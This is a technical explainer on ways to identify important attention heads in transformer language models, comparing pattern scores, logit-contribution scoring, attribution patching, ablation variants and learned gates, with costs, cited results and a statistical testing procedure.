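Neither attention patterns nor layers are reliable enough to identify important heads on their own. Testing every head directly avoids relying on either, but it is slow in a large model. Researchers therefore need a fast way to score heads and produce a shortlist, and a test of whether the shortlist is right.

### What each method measures and costs

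To first order, a head's importance depends on where it attends, what its OV circuit writes and how the rest of the network responds. The main methods differ in how many of these factors they include. The table shows the compute needed to score every head on one input, for a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass.

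| Method | What it measures | Cost per input | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pattern score** | Where the head attends | 1 forward pass | Leaves out what the head writes and what reads it |
| **Output-based score** | Attention, and what the head writes towards the answer | 1 forward pass | Misses effects that pass through later components |
| **Attribution patching** | Straight-line estimate of the total effect | 2 forward, 1 backward | Fails when attention is near 0 or 1, or when effects cancel |
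| **AtP*** | The same, with two corrections | Under 4 forward, $L + 1$ backward | Can still miss heads |
| **Ablation of each head** | Total effect | $LH + 1$ forward | Depends on the replacement, and backups can hide the effect |
| **Activation patching of each head** | Total effect of the difference between two prompts | $LH + 2$ forward | Misses what the prompts share |
| **Learned gates** | Effect while other heads are also scaled down | 1 forward and 1 backward per training step | Varies between training runs |

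In a model with 36 layers of 32 heads each, scoring the heads by attention pattern on 100 prompts takes 100 forward passes. Attribution patching takes 200 forward and 100 backward passes, and ablating each head individually takes 115,300 forward passes.

### Scoring retrieval heads by what they write

Retrieval heads find information in a long text. Wu and colleagues (2025) identify them by hiding a short passage, called a needle, in a long text and asking about it. A head gets credit when the token it attends to most is in the needle and matches the token the model is writing. This method works for questions that the model can answer by copying the word the head attends to. But if the needle places Yuki beside the Eiffel Tower and the question asks who lives in Paris, a useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" while the model writes "Yuki", and so get no credit. On questions like this,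 the highest score of any head fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, propose a score called LOCOS that includes the OV circuit. They first calculate how much each token $j$ contributes, through the head, to the logit of the right answer:

$$\phi_{ij} = A_{ij}\, u^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $u$ is the vector the model uses to score the answer token, and $i$ is the token where the model is about to write it. The head's score compares the needle with the rest of the text:

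$$S(h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{ij} - \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{ij}\Big]$$

where $n$ is the length of the needle and $N$ is the length of the whole text. In an illustrative case from the paper, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens, so the head scores about 4.5.

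Gema and colleagues tested the score by disabling the 50 highest-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B and giving the model 800 new questions that required more than copying. The table shows ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Heads disabled in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Random heads (range over sets of up to 50) | 0.358–0.402 |
| Top 50 by Wu and colleagues' score, on the new kind of question | 0.337 |
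| Top 50 by Wu and colleagues' score, on copying questions | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by attention to the needle compared with the rest of the text | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |

Measuring what heads write accounts for only part of the gap between 0.292 and 0.000, because the two scores also differ in other ways. Using the LOCOS formula with attention alone in place of $\phi_{ij}$ gives 0.148, which closes about half of the gap without any information about the OV circuit.

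The advantage of LOCOS over this attention-only score also varies between models. In Qwen3-32B, disabling the 50 heads ranked highest by LOCOS left ROUGE-L at 0.077, compared with 0.346 for the 50 ranked highest by attention alone. The two methods did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, attention alone did better when 20 heads were disabled, leaving ROUGE-L at 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. LOCOS was more reliable across the six models, but a well-designed attention score sometimes matched or beat it.

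Gema and colleagues call their intervention mean ablation, but they averaged each head's query vector rather than its output. The head's attention then no longer depended on the question and spread roughly evenly over the text, while its OV circuit still worked. The collapse to 0.000 therefore shows that the model relied on where these heads attended. The heads' outputs helped to identify which heads' attention mattered.

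Disabling the top LOCOS heads left arithmetic and recall of well-known facts near normal, although the right answers there also depend on logits. This is evidence against the objection that a score based on the answer's logit is bound to pick heads whose removal lowers that logit. As another check, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, and performance stayed near normal. They describe these as heads that support the answer mainly from outside the needle. This is weaker evidence because a head that attends to the needle and lowers the answer's logit also gets a negative score, and removing such a head would not be expected to do harm.

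The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of depth. In Qwen3-8B, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads that share keys and values are all in layers 29 to 34 of 36, while the random heads came from the whole model. LOCOS may favour late layers because it counts only the direct path to the output. The top ten heads found by activation patching were also in the upper layers, so the concentration is probably not just a product of the score, though only two of those heads were in the LOCOS top ten.

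Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) tried adding layer weighting to an output-based score in a 12-layer classifier that detects malicious prompts. They multiplied each head's contribution to the logits by its share of its layer's output and by the layer's share of the model's attention output. Among heads that dominated when the classifier caught an attack, ablating six chosen by the combined score lowered F1, a measure of accuracy, by 0.014, slightly more than the 0.009 drop for six chosen by logit contribution alone. Among heads that dominated on harmless prompts, the order reversed, with drops of 0.009 for the combined score and 0.015 for logit contribution alone, so weighting by layer and head size gave no consistent benefit.

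### Gradient estimates and the heads they miss

Attribution patching includes the effects through later components that LOCOS leaves out. Kramár and colleagues use it as a filter, then patch components individually in order of their estimated effects. This reveals any estimates that were too high. A component whose effect was greatly underestimated may never be patched, so their improved version, AtP*, aims mainly to avoid missing such components.

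One correction is the exact softmax calculation described earlier. The other, GradDrop, deals with direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. It repeats the estimate $L$ times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and combines the absolute values:

$$\hat c(h) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat I_\ell(h)\big|$$

In the earlier cancellation example, the straight-line estimate was 0.01, while the true effect was 0.1. Suppose that head is in a 12-layer model and its indirect effect passes through one later layer. The estimate is 1.0 when that later layer is blocked, 0 when the head's own layer is blocked, and 0.01 when any one of the other ten is blocked. GradDrop's estimate is (1.0 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.1. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the larger estimate makes the head much more likely to reach the shortlist.

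To estimate how much a shortlist has missed, Kramár and colleagues also patch many random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest missed effect. The bound assumes that component effects are roughly additive, so it could be too low if heads compensate for each other.

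### Zero, mean and optimal ablation

Direct tests avoid the errors of a straight-line estimate, but the result still depends on what replaces the head's output. In *optimal ablation*, the replacement is the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h = a)),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the new prediction is from it. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced this method to separate two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing gives them misleading information, such as a value that normally signals a different input. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less average damage than the best constant, so optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum.

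An invented example shows how the choice can change which head looks most important. Each head writes a single number:

- **Head X** writes 4 on every input, and the model fails without it.
- **Head Y** writes 10 on one input in ten and 0 on the rest. A later neuron treats anything above 0.5 as a signal.
- **Head Z** writes +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. If it writes 0, the model has to guess.

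| Head | Errors after zero ablation | Errors after mean ablation | Errors after optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Y** | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| **Z** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each method ranks a different head as most important. Mean ablation makes Y look important because it replaces Y's output with its average, 1, which activates the later neuron on every input.

The rankings also differ in a real model. Li and Janson ablated the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, using several methods. They compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. For the median component,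 optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so much of what the usual methods measure on this task may be spoofing.

Optimal ablation doesn't suit every purpose. It requires training a replacement for each head, and it gives head X an importance of zero even though deleting X would break the model. An engineer who plans to delete heads without compensating for them should use zero ablation, which makes the same change. A researcher who wants to know which heads carry information about the input should prefer optimal or counterfactual ablation, or at least check that mean and resample ablation agree.

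### Learned gates

Ablating one head at a time can also miss heads that matter only in combination. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjust all the heads at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1 and train only the gates, with the model's weights frozen. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) - \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

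The left sum rewards correct predictions. In the right sum, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse sigmoid function, clipped so that it can't dominate. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1, and a negative $\lambda$ towards 0.

The gates are first trained with $\lambda = 0$. Two copies are then trained further from that point, one with a positive $\lambda$ to give $G^+$ and one with a negative $\lambda$ to give $G^-$. The gate of an irrelevant head should move in whichever direction $\lambda$ pushes it, while the gate of a head that affects the task should resist at least one of the two pushes.

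| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected result of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Facilitating** | High | High | $G^-$ | Worse performance |
| **Interfering** | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Better performance |
| **Irrelevant** | High | Low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ | No change |

Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, grammar and common-sense questions. Ablating heads in order of each score changed the probability of the right answer as expected. Heads that activation patching had identified as important also had higher facilitation scores than other heads, based on each head's highest score over 10 or 20 training runs.

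Nam and colleagues needed several runs because the classes were unstable. On the grammar questions, about 70% of heads were facilitating in at least one of ten runs, but at most 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. On mathematics, 18% to 38% were facilitating in every run. They conclude that a model contains many overlapping sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. This supports claim (c), since a head's layer and weights are the same in every run. It also means a head's class in one run is weak evidence of its role in the intact model. Closing a gate is a form of zero ablation, so gating is also vulnerable to spoofing.

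A variant of the method can test for narrower roles by training gates to preserve performance on one version of a task while destroying performance on another. Nam and colleagues used five tasks to train gates that preserved performance when the task was explained by examples and destroyed it when the task was explained by an instruction. They then tested the gates on a task not used in training, turning singular words into plurals. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 92% with examples, but from 98% to 0% with an instruction. A single facilitation score would not have distinguished heads that help the model work out the task from heads that carry it out.

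### Choosing heads for a faster model

*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used head selection to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. In full attention, every token can draw on every earlier token, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention compresses earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size, which takes less computation but makes exact details harder to retrieve. Many models combine the two by using full attention in some layers and linear attention in the rest.

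In Qwen3-1.7B, Tan and colleagues found that only a few heads within each layer contributed much to the right answer on a retrieval task, while the outputs of neighbouring layers changed gradually, with no clear boundary at which to switch types of attention. They used a few forward passes on a small set of examples to identify the heads critical to retrieval, kept full attention only in those heads, and then retrained the model. With full attention in one head in eight, it matched the long-text performance of a model with full attention in one layer in four.

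This suggests that choosing heads can be more efficient than choosing layers, even though the critical heads were concentrated in deeper layers. But retraining lets other heads adapt, so the result doesn't show how important the selected heads were in the original model.

### A procedure for finding important heads

The following procedure uses cheap scores to propose heads and interventions to decide between them.

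1. **Fix the test.** Choose the task, the measure and the replacement in advance, and set aside examples for the final test.
2. **Propose heads.** Combine the top heads from a pattern score, an output-based score and attribution patching, since each misses different heads. Measure attention from several sets of tokens.
3. **Intervene on each head.** Ablate or patch each shortlisted head on the new examples, with at least two kinds of replacement. Check that the code removes one head and not a slice of the whole layer's output.
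4. **Intervene on groups.** Remove the shortlisted heads together as well, because self-repair can hide the effect of losing one.
5. **Compare with the same layers.** Repeat the group test with many random sets that have the same number of heads from each layer.
6. **Separate pattern from depth.** Report the correlation between score and effect within layers as well as across them. This requires effects for all heads in at least some layers, not only the shortlisted ones.
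7. **Look for missed heads.** Patch random subsets of the heads that did not make the shortlist.

The correlation within layers comes from subtracting each layer's average before comparing heads:

$$r_{\text{within}} = \operatorname{corr}\big(s_h - \bar s_{\ell(h)},\ I(h) - \bar I_{\ell(h)}\big)$$

where $s_h$ is the head's score, $\ell(h)$ is its layer, and the bars denote averages over that layer. In the earlier invented example of six heads, the correlation across layers was 0.95 and this one is −1. To find out whether a correlation could be due to chance, a researcher can shuffle the scores many times within each layer.

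In the model with 1,152 heads, testing each of 100 shortlisted heads on 100 prompts takes about 10,000 forward passes. Comparing the whole shortlist with 250 random sets of heads takes another 25,000. The total is about a third of the number needed to ablate every head individually.

### How many random sets a test needs

The p-value introduced earlier is $(b+1)/(R+1)$, where $b$ is the number of the $R$ layer-matched sets that match the chosen heads' effect, so it can't fall below $1/(R+1)$, however large that effect is. A researcher who tests several shortlists must also correct for the greater chance of a false positive, most simply by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction).

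| Random sets | Smallest possible p | After correction for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

If 12 shortlists are each compared with 20 random sets, none can pass the usual threshold of 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons. With 250 random sets, a shortlist passes only if no random set matches it, because one match raises its corrected p-value to 0.096. Kadir and Sonntag's main comparison of 12 sets of visual heads used 250 random sets, which was just enough to detect a clear result.

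Significance tests are more limited for single heads. In a layer of 32 heads, a head can be compared with only 31 others, so its p-value can't be below 1/32, or 0.031. Correcting for two tests raises that minimum to 0.063, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A claim about one head therefore has to rest on the size of its effect and on whether the effect recurs with new examples, other replacements and, where possible, retrained models.

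### When a cheaper search is enough

A pattern score can be enough when the task is literal copying and the head's OV circuit is known to copy. Gema and colleagues prove that in this case, under simplifying assumptions, Wu and colleagues' score and LOCOS rank heads identically. A pattern score is also a reasonable first filter before an intervention if missing a few heads would do little harm. It isn't enough for deciding which heads to delete or monitor for unwanted behaviour, since missing one could do serious harm.

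Limiting the search to certain layers is justified when the architecture rules out the others. For instance, an induction head that relies on a previous-token head can't be in the first layer. A researcher can also ablate each layer's entire attention output in turn, which takes only $L$ forward passes per input, and set aside layers where this has little effect. That test can miss a layer whose heads' effects cancel out or are backed up by heads in other layers, so it is worth checking a few heads from the excluded layers.

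A layer range found in another model is a weaker reason to limit which heads are tested. The ten highest-scoring groups of heads under LOCOS were all in the last quarter of the layers in three Qwen3 models, but in Gemma-3-12B they ranged from the first layer to the last. Applying the Qwen3 range to Gemma-3-12B would have excluded some of its highest-scoring heads.
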